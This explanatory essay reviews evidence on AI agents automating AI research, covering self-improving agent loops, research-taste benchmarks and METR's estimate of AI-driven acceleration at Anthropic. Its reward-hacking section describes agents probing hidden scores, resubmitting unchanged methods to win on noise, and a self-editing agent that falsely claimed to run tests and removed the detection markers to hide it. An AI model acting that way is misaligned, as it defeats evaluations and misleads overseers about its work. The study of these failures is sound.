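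Seven acceptances are weaker evidence than they appear. If every grade were pure chance, 100 grades would still set about 4.2 new records on average after the first (½ + ⅓ + … + 1/100). Two other complete runs accepted only two and four rewrites. The better evidence is that the final version matched or beat Weco's agent on all four benchmarks that played no part in the selection. On one of them, which involved speeding up or improving the core of a weather-forecasting program, an earlier version did slightly better than the final one. Both did much better than the original agent, though no selection task involved weather.

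The accepted rewrites address problems familiar to anyone who builds agents. The original agent always worked on its best solution so far and could get stuck. The final version divides its attempts among five strategies and, every five steps, tries to improve the best solution with a different strategy. It also reads a short summary of past attempts instead of the full record, which typically made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter. Shorter prompts can allow more attempts on a fixed budget.

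People had found something similar by hand. *FML-bench* (2026) compared research agents on 18 tasks. A simple agent that kept improving its best solution nearly matched the best of the more elaborate ones, and an agent that searched more widely only when it got stuck beat them all. AIDE² seems to have automated this kind of competent engineering, which is enough to improve an agent but doesn't involve a new idea about how agents should work.

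### A better system or a better improver

For the gains to compound, a rewritten agent has to find more improvements than the previous version did with the same effort. A higher score doesn't guarantee this, because an agent might become much faster at optimizing weather programs but no better at working out what is wrong with another agent's code.

In the eight-day AIDE² run, Weco's commercial agent did all the rewriting of the research agent. The research agent kept getting better, but the agent improving it stayed the same throughout, so the run by itself could not show compounding.

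Researchers can test for recursive self-improvement by giving the old and new systems the same improvement task and budget, then comparing the results. Srikanth and colleagues call this an ignition test. They started from version 47, the best agent from the first half of their run. Version 47 did the rewriting in three test runs of 50 steps each, and Weco's commercial agent, which had produced version 47, did it in three others of the same length.

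The runs with version 47 ended at an average grade of 0.780, and those with the commercial agent at 0.782. Version 47 came close to its final level after about 20 steps, while the commercial agent took about 40. With three runs each, the difference in speed could easily be chance, and Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive. They did not have the budget for the extra runs needed for a firm answer.

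The eight-day run finished at almost the same level, 0.778. The final scores may also be similar because all the versions used one fairly small model, Gemini 3 Flash, and better software may already have brought it close to the highest score it can reach on these tasks. In that case, even a much better improver would not finish higher, only sooner. A more informative test would leave more room for improvement, perhaps by using harder tasks or a model that also changes.

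The Darwin Gödel Machine offers slightly more positive evidence. Scores rose more when the improved agents edited themselves than when the original agent did all the editing, which suggests that the agents did become better improvers. However, the comparison rests on very few runs, and the programming tasks closely resembled the work of editing an agent. Skill at designing training methods may not carry over to self-improvement in the same way.

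There is good evidence that AI agents can improve agents, but very little either way on whether the improved agents are better at making further improvements. The agent in *Infinity Machine* (October 2026) can modify its own harness, but all its discoveries so far have come from the unmodified version. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), a review, calls it an open question whether self-improvement compounds beyond bounded benchmarks. In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues describe a related problem that one paper calls "scientific amnesia", in which agents do better from one research project to the next without accumulating any knowledge of method.

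### Whether agents change how a model learns

Rewriting a harness leaves the model inside it unchanged, whereas a better training algorithm would improve every later model, including the ones that do the next round of research. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can design such an algorithm. It used ten existing research projects, eight with a working training method and two with another working way of producing a model. An agent had four hours on one graphics chip to change a project's code, with a quick, rough score to guide it. The researchers then ran the code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model on a test that the agent could not run.

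On their scale, 0.1 is the result of the project's original algorithm and 1 is a perfect score. For anything better than the original,

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

Six systems made 290 attempts and averaged 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, closing about 17% of the gap between the original algorithm's score and a perfect one. The scale makes progress look small, since a perfect score on one task would require a model to predict every word of a text with certainty. However, the scale does not explain why more than 40% of the attempts scored below the original algorithm.

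More importantly, the agents left the way the model learns unchanged in 141 of the 263 attempts that could be classified. In these, they trained for longer, adjusted settings such as the learning rate, or changed which saved version of the model to keep. In the other 122, they changed something more basic, such as the quantity that training tries to minimize or the rule for updating the model. Those 122 attempts averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the other 141.

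Agents tune what surrounds the learning algorithm more often than they redesign the algorithm, even though redesigning tends to score higher. Stronger systems were also more likely to redesign, so the 0.1 gap in score cannot be attributed entirely to redesigning. When Chi and colleagues gave agents more time to reason, the share that changed how the model learns rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

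That is evidence for the extension view, because an agent that lacked the ability to redesign a training method would not gain it by thinking for longer. However, the most successful redesigns that Chi and colleagues describe used known techniques. For one puzzle game, the original method was reinforcement learning. The agents with perfect scores instead generated puzzles, used a solver to find the best moves, and trained the model to copy them. They judged the problem well and made a real change to the algorithm, but the technique they switched to, imitation learning, is decades old.

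The test is also short, and an idea like the transformer might need far more than four hours of development and a much larger model before it showed its value. The systems tested were from the summer of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. The low scores are a reason to doubt that those agents could sustain recursive self-improvement by themselves, but they are weak evidence about what the next models can do.

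### How a loop comes to exploit its own score

A self-improvement loop keeps any change that raises its score. The score only approximates what people want, so a change can raise it by improving the work, by luck, or by exploiting a flaw in the measurement, which researchers call reward hacking. The loop can't distinguish these cases from the score alone. The more changes it tries, the more likely it is to find a flaw, and each later version then builds on the one that exploited it.

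The agents in the April experiment found several flaws that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the overall score, but not the correct answers. So they took the five examples they were least sure of, changed one prediction at a time, and resubmitted. They could tell whether the new answer or the old one was right by whether the score rose or fell. On the coding task, where the student was supposed to learn from its weak teacher to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the program instead. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

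Agents can also exploit random variation in scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the reported results.

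An agent that rewrites its own code can also interfere with how it is measured. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a habit of claiming to have run tests that it had never run. Its creators asked it to fix this, and they used special markers in its output to detect the false claims. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, which hid the false claims without stopping them.

AIDE² guards against reward hacking by showing the research agent only the public score while the outer loop selects on hidden data, so a trick that raises only the public score doesn't help an agent get selected. Srikanth and colleagues also tested for reward hacking on a task outside the selection set, in which agents wrote fast programs for graphics chips. They counted a program as reward hacking when it looked fast by itself but the gain did not survive in real training. The rate fell from 55% for the original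 agent to 32% for the final version, while Weco's commercial agent had a rate of 39%. With only 38 test cases, the fall amounts to about nine cases.

Even so, one of the accepted changes affected the scoring. A single failed test had been crashing the whole hidden evaluation for one task, and the final version included a patch that stopped this. The patch was a legitimate repair, as Srikanth and colleagues present it, but it could have raised the score without making the agent any better at research. An illegitimate change to the same code could have raised the score much further.

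Hidden data, limits on submissions and a second AI system that reads the code all make exploits harder. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions worked only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours. They expect the main constraint on this kind of research to shift from having ideas to designing scores that agents can raise only by doing the intended work. People did most of that design work in every experiment described here.

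## Tests of whether AI can choose good research problems

In nearly all the experiments with research agents, people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. Doing that well takes research taste, the ability that people most often say AI lacks. Researchers have separately tested some of the skills that make up taste: choosing the next experiment, predicting how it will turn out, and judging written proposals. Taste also includes picking a problem worth years of work, which is much harder to test because nobody knows whether the choice was right until years later.

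### Choosing the next experiment

Anthropic tested how well Claude chooses the next step in research, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered. Several Claude models read only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

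This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's judgment had been poor. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that research consisted only of these two kinds of moment, and that a share p of them were detours. Claude would then win

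0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

of all comparisons, which reaches 50% only when p is about 0.68. Claude would have the better judgment overall only if researchers went wrong about two-thirds of the time.

The comparison between models is more reliable, since all of them were tested on the same moments. The 13-point rise is probably real, although with 129 moments each score has a margin of error of about 8 points. But nobody carried out Claude's suggestions, so the judge had to guess where they would have led.

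In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) avoided that guesswork by running the experiments. They wrote eight new AI research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. The model under test described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent wrote and ran the code. Every model used the same coding agent, so being a better programmer was no advantage. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one GPU. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

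A model's score is its compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs for the same result

If a model takes 20 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

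This is the best evidence so far that at least one part of taste improves along with models' other abilities. But the models have mainly become faster at reaching a good result. The quality of their final results, compared with the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

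Jaffe and Sherburn used another model to rate the originality of 540 final submissions. Neither these nor about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts had a component that was missing from the existing literature. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified a known component. On problems of this size, both people and models could do well without inventing anything, as claim B would predict.

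Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method for four of the problems, so the models had to build their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison is harsh on the models because the experts could see the score. Still, the drops suggest that some of the models' apparent taste depends on a quick, accurate score designed by someone else.

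### Predicting the result

A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out can skip it and use the computing time for one whose result is less certain. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems can be more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

Jaffe and Sherburn set a harder version of this task, in which models had to predict exact scores. They took 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four of their problems. A model saw the problem, a description of the experiment, and the scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt. Its error on each one was

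error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between earlier scores

with a maximum of 2. Simply repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because results vary by chance. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this by running 24 of the experiments nine times each.

The best models have closed half of that gap, with an error of about 0.41. Progress has been slow, at around 0.05 a year, and on the current trend models would close 90% of the gap in October 2030. Over the past year, models have become much better at choosing experiments but only slightly better at predicting the experiments' scores. A researcher may not need exact forecasts to choose well, as long as they can tell roughly which ideas are promising and react sensibly to the results.

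The philosopher Khosrowi describes a case from biology in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*. Researchers at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist a question about how genes move between bacteria. The AI's top-ranked hypothesis matched a mechanism that the researchers had confirmed in the laboratory but not yet published. This is only one success, and the biologists had chosen the question.

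Using published results makes such tests easier to build but harder to interpret, because a model may remember the answer. One commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* suggests checking for this by giving the model only a paper's title and authors and asking for every detail it can recall. Jaffe and Sherburn avoided the problem by writing new tasks and keeping them private.

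### Judging proposals and papers

A laboratory that can't staff every proposal has to compare them before running experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

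The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with that researcher 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed that proposal with the first researcher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

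Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. This is some evidence for the distinct-capacity view, but the margins of error are about 10 points either way, so the test could easily miss a modest difference between models.

The human score of 77% describes the clearest cases. Before the discussions, and without any selection for confidence, researchers agreed on only 53% of the pairs that answered the same question, hardly better than chance. For many pairs, then, there was no expert consensus for a model to match. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and another hour to discuss them. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

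Some of the models' errors seem to come from biases more than from a missing ability. The instructions told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its research question, but models did so anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated preference by as much as 25 points. More reasoning helped Fable 5, whose accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest.

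One way to avoid relying on expert opinion is to wait and see which research other people use. *TastyBench* does this with citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations:

V(t) = dC/dt

In one test, models compared short descriptions of 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, and their choices produced a ranking of which papers would gather citations fastest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all about equally bad at predicting this. No human researchers tried the task, so it is unclear whether anyone could do it well.

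Citations are a poor measure of taste. Researchers cite papers that are useful, but also papers that are easy to build on, come from a famous group or belong to a fashionable topic. The sample also included only papers with at least 20 citations, so the models only had to rank successes against one another. This did not test whether they could tell a success from a failure, which is the more important skill for someone deciding what to work on.

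### Doing a research organization's work

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has tried to automate its own work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

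*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that in November none of six models met the standard on any task. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability.

Models failed every task partly because of how Epoch chooses the tasks. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks models master, the remaining tasks will always be ones they fail.

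Some of the failures in October were failures of taste. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those empty runs as a key finding about the models it was testing. An automated researcher that made this mistake could base later work on a false result. In general, models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that call for judgment. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 included too much information, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart.

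Hong and colleagues also found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. This contradicts the common expectation that ideas are the hard part. But a direction that looks promising can still turn out badly, as with the AI-generated ideas that lost much of their advantage once researchers tried them.

### Why the tests disagree

| Test | What counts as the right answer | When it is known | Best result |
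|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's next-step test | The opinion of a Claude judge that knows how the session ended | By the end of the session | 64% on human detours |
| Jaffe and Sherburn's test | The measured result of the experiments | Within hours | 2.3 times as efficient as the expert baseline |
| Baig and colleagues' test | One confident researcher's preference | Immediately, but nobody carries out the proposals | 60%, against 77% for humans |
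| *TastyBench* | How fast a paper gathers citations | After more than a year | Poor, with no human comparison |
| Hong's test | Epoch AI's standard for its employees | After a person reviews the work | None of six models met the standard |

Models do best when an experiment can settle the question within hours. One explanation is that they learn to judge research problems better where feedback is quick, because companies can train them by trial and error on similar problems. Another is that tests without quick feedback measure agreement with experienced researchers instead of good judgment. A model that disagrees with a researcher about a proposal may have poor judgment, or it may be right. It would help to carry out both proposals in a sample of pairs that the model and the researcher ranked differently, but this would take far more work than asking for opinions.

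Training also gets much harder as outcomes take longer to arrive. It takes roughly 200 choices to distinguish a researcher who picks the better of two projects 60% of the time from one who picks at random. If each project takes an afternoon on one chip, a company with 200 pairs of chips can have all the outcomes by the evening. If each project takes a team three years, the company cannot realistically get them. A human researcher who spends three years on each project also sees few outcomes, about ten in a 30-year career, so some of what people call taste in choosing projects that long may well be luck.

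Companies could instead train models on choices whose outcomes are known quickly and hope that the skill carries over to longer projects. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet be training models directly to choose experiments well. If so, the recent improvement was a by-product of other training, which would be some evidence that such skills can carry over. But going from coding to a 40-hour project is a much smaller step than going from a 40-hour project to one that lasts years.

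Experts' preferences are available much sooner than outcomes, but models may learn the wrong things from them. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' preferences, the models often adopted crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. The examples helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Claude Opus 5.

A better evaluator would solve only part of the problem. In their survey, Chen and colleagues distinguish the difficulty of checking whether research is good from that of deciding what is worth checking. For example, Lean can confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it gives no reason to work on that hypothesis instead of another unproved statement.

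### Whether prediction can identify what deserves pursuit

The results on choosing experiments fit Anthropic's suggestion that taste is one more skill that models fail at for a while and then acquire, but so far the results on judging proposals do not. A more basic, philosophical objection is that a system that learns to make predictions may not be learning the right thing.

Khosrowi distinguishes execution, where people supply the goal, from agenda-setting, deciding what is worth finding out. Philosophers call an idea "pursuitworthy" if it deserves further work, whether or not it turns out to be true. Some AI systems are now designed to identify such ideas by learning from past research. One type takes pairs of concepts that no paper has studied together and predicts which pairs scientists will connect or which will attract many citations.

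Khosrowi raises several concerns about turning those predictions into recommendations. The research record contains only work that someone funded, carried out and published, so a system can learn what scientists tend to do without learning what they should have done. The most useful recommendation might be a promising idea that hardly anyone would otherwise pursue. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If a system forecasts that a topic will become popular and funders act on the forecast, the topic attracts money and researchers and becomes popular, whether or not it was a good choice.

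Researchers also disagree about the standard. Gu and Krenn, whose work Khosrowi discusses, asked 110 research group leaders to rate how interesting 4,400 AI-generated ideas were. Nearly a quarter scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Gu and Krenn then trained two systems to predict the ratings. Such a system may become good at predicting what group leaders find interesting, but an interesting idea can still be wrong, impractical or unimportant.

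These concerns apply more strongly to systems that predict what scientists will do than to systems that predict how nature or a computer will behave. In materials science and medicine, Sourati and Evans built a system to look for hypotheses that people are unlikely to consider, and they report that these hypotheses did better than published discoveries. They could do this because they had a definite target, such as finding a material with a particular electrical property. Khosrowi presents the concerns as open questions and does not claim that machines can never set an agenda.

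AI companies also have a fairly definite target, since they broadly agree that they want more capable models for less computing. This removes some of the dispute about standards, but a company that runs only the experiments its models recommend still won't learn which of the rejected ones would have worked. It could run a random sample of the rejected ideas to find out. That would take little computing for small experiments but a great deal for full-scale training runs, where good judgment about what to try matters most.

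Another approach is to define what makes a problem interesting without asking people at all. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who also proposed the Gödel machine, did this in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). Put simply, his definition is

interestingness = bits needed to describe the data before learning − bits needed after learning

Random noise scores zero because learning cannot shorten its description. A pattern the system already knows also scores zero. The highest scores go to data with a pattern the system can learn but hasn't yet. A system can use this score as a reward and explore without human ratings.

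But the system can calculate the quantity only after it has learned something. To choose a problem, it has to predict how much it will learn, and it has very little to base that prediction on when the problem takes years. The definition also counts every saved bit equally, so a long, trivial pattern can score higher than a short, important one. Zahavy's objection to compression applies here too, since Einstein would have earned little reward under this measure for pursuing curved spacetime.

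## How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

Tests of single skills can't show how much faster a whole company works, because slow steps elsewhere may offset the gain. METR, which had looked for an acceleration in public records of discovery, also looked for one inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equal to about two and a half full-time people, who interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training runs, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

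METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's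 internal systems or unreleased models.

### How METR measured the pace

No single benchmark covers the whole period, because models go from failing a test to nearly perfect scores within a year or two. Anthropic therefore uses an index called AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. The method is item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In a simple form,

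expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Given enough models with overlapping sets of tests, a program can find the values that best fit all the scores. The guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

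To look for a change of pace, analysts plot the index against time, fit one straight line before a chosen date and another after it, and compare the slopes:

acceleration = slope after / slope before

For October 2025, METR estimates a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. So in the past year, Anthropic has made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the earlier rate.

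Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure is 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the 1.9 estimate would still roughly hold.

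The estimate also depends on models the public has never seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the data from public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation much harder to defend.

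### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, an index that now rises 1.9 times as fast as before would rise about 1.2 times as fast without AI (1 + 0.2 × 0.9).

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, although larger training runs do produce better models whoever does the research. It thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI's contribution to research in late 2025. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. The 80% figure therefore concerns what keeps the pace high now, not what first raised it. METR's reasons for the figure were redacted, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at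 METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

AI progress has nearly doubled in speed before, and AI systems doing research were not the cause. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, at about the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes nearly all of that faster growth, and the new acceleration is in addition to it. But the earlier speedup shows that one good training method, developed by people, can increase the index's growth rate about as much as METR's whole estimate.

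Anthropic's own statements shifted in the same direction as METR's, though more slowly in public. In its public risk report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2x, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

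Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. It applies if Anthropic observes or expects such progress. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

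### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Before METR's assessment, most of the public evidence came from Anthropic. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Code merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times as high. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI.

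The 80% figure is the least informative of the three about speed, because Claude could write every line of code without making the company faster if people spent all the time they saved on checking it. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that the true uplift in March was probably somewhat less than fourfold.

There are good reasons to distrust the fourfold figure in particular. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and thought it provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, open-source programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually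 made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for not making clear what the fourfold figure meant or how far it believed it.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to get an estimate out of the code instead. He starts from a standard formula in economics for output that needs two ingredients:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

β is the share of their time that researchers spent on code before AI, which Kwa puts at about half. If the amount of other work stays the same and the amount of code rises eightfold, output rises by

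8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Extra code adds less and less research when thinking, reading and interpreting results don't increase along with it. In this formula, a researcher needs four times as much code to do twice as much research.

The formula assumes that code can partly replace other work, and Kwa checked how much this assumption matters. If code and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the time it freed would at most double the other half of the job. The eightfold rise in code rules that out. If code is a fairly poor substitute, the figures imply that coding has become 23 times faster and now takes 17% of researchers' time, for an uplift of 2.75. If it is a very good substitute, coding has become only 4.2 times faster and takes 95% of their time, for an uplift of 3.07. The uplift barely changes, partly because of a mathematical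 coincidence that occurs when the increase in code is close to e², or about 7.4.

A bigger worry is whether a line of code today is worth as much as a line in 2024. Kwa considers several reasons why it might not be:

- AI may help most with unimportant code. If so, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's trial, programmers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. At Kwa's central value of 1.83, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4 and the uplift to about 2.
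- People now produce code that they would never have bothered to write. Staff at METR, for instance, have made web interfaces and diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on one another.

Kwa's own estimate is about 2.5, although he says others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A commenter on his post described something similar in product development, where AI let people test more ideas but good ones turned up about as often as before.

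A researcher who gets 2.8 times as much done still doesn't make research 2.8 times faster, because experiments need chips as well as people. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

speed of research = (labour)^0.55 × (computing)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55). Correcting for wordier code lowers this to about 1.5. Eight times as much code may therefore mean that research is 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

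Cotra works in the opposite direction, using METR's doubling to estimate the uplift to researchers' labour. Capability comes from better methods and larger training runs. Suppose that each supplied half of the earlier growth and that training runs keep growing at their old rate. Methods then have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double (½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2). Cotra allows for methods improving 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiments contribute about equally to finding better methods, the uplift to labour has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra estimates an uplift of about 10 by autumn. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

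Ten is far above the 2.8 that Kwa derived from the code. Some of the difference comes from newer models, since Kwa's data end in the spring, and from AI's help with work other than coding, which Kwa left out. But part of it may arise because METR's estimate of a doubling is too high, or because AI caused less of that doubling. On the same assumptions, METR's lower estimate of 1.4 would require methods to improve only 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of about 3 before any allowance for harder problems. The code figures fit 1.4 better than 1.9.

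### What compounding would look like

A doubled pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rises by 20 in one year. At least three patterns would produce that, and they differ greatly in what comes next. These are invented numbers, in points gained per half-year:

| Pattern | First half-year | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
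| A single jump | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A lasting change of pace | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Compounding | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 |

After one year all three have gained 20 points. After two years they have gained 30, 40 and 65.

METR's data count against a jump with nothing after it, but they don't settle which of the other two possibilities is right. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits quite well. That would make the lasting change smaller than 1.9. The successive estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 don't show that the pace rose between two dates, because the second comes from refitting the trend with more models.

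With more data, the right test would resemble one that Epoch AI ran on older results. Epoch fitted several kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. It then compared how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed acceleration, apparently driven by reasoning models. The curve would show compounding only if it kept steepening through several generations of models, even after analysts accounted for growth in computing and staff.

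Cotra's argument about easy improvements implies that AI's contribution must keep growing if Anthropic maintains the doubled pace without adding people or chips any faster than before. AI would then be speeding up its own improvement, but only just enough to make up for using up the easy improvements faster.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, takes the assessment as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but as only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). An explosion depends on whether the loop can accelerate with a fixed supply of computing, and Anthropic's supply was not fixed. The doubling rules out the view that a lack of computing cancels out nearly any gain in labour, but a shortage could still slow progress later. METR foresees no obvious bottleneck in the next year, but Anthropic redacted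 that analysis too.

### Faster research with people still in charge

The assessment is the best evidence so far for claim B, that AI research can advance without whatever ability models may lack. People at Anthropic chose the goals throughout the period. In a passage Kwa quotes, the company said in April that the acceleration from Mythos Preview was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". If METR is even roughly right, a company can speed up research a great deal by automating execution and leaving most of the judgment to people.

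It is much weaker evidence about claim A, that discovery is an extension of what models can already do. METR's conclusion is about well-specified tasks, and a benchmark needs a goal and a way to score answers. A model could gain many points on the index without getting better at choosing a research direction.

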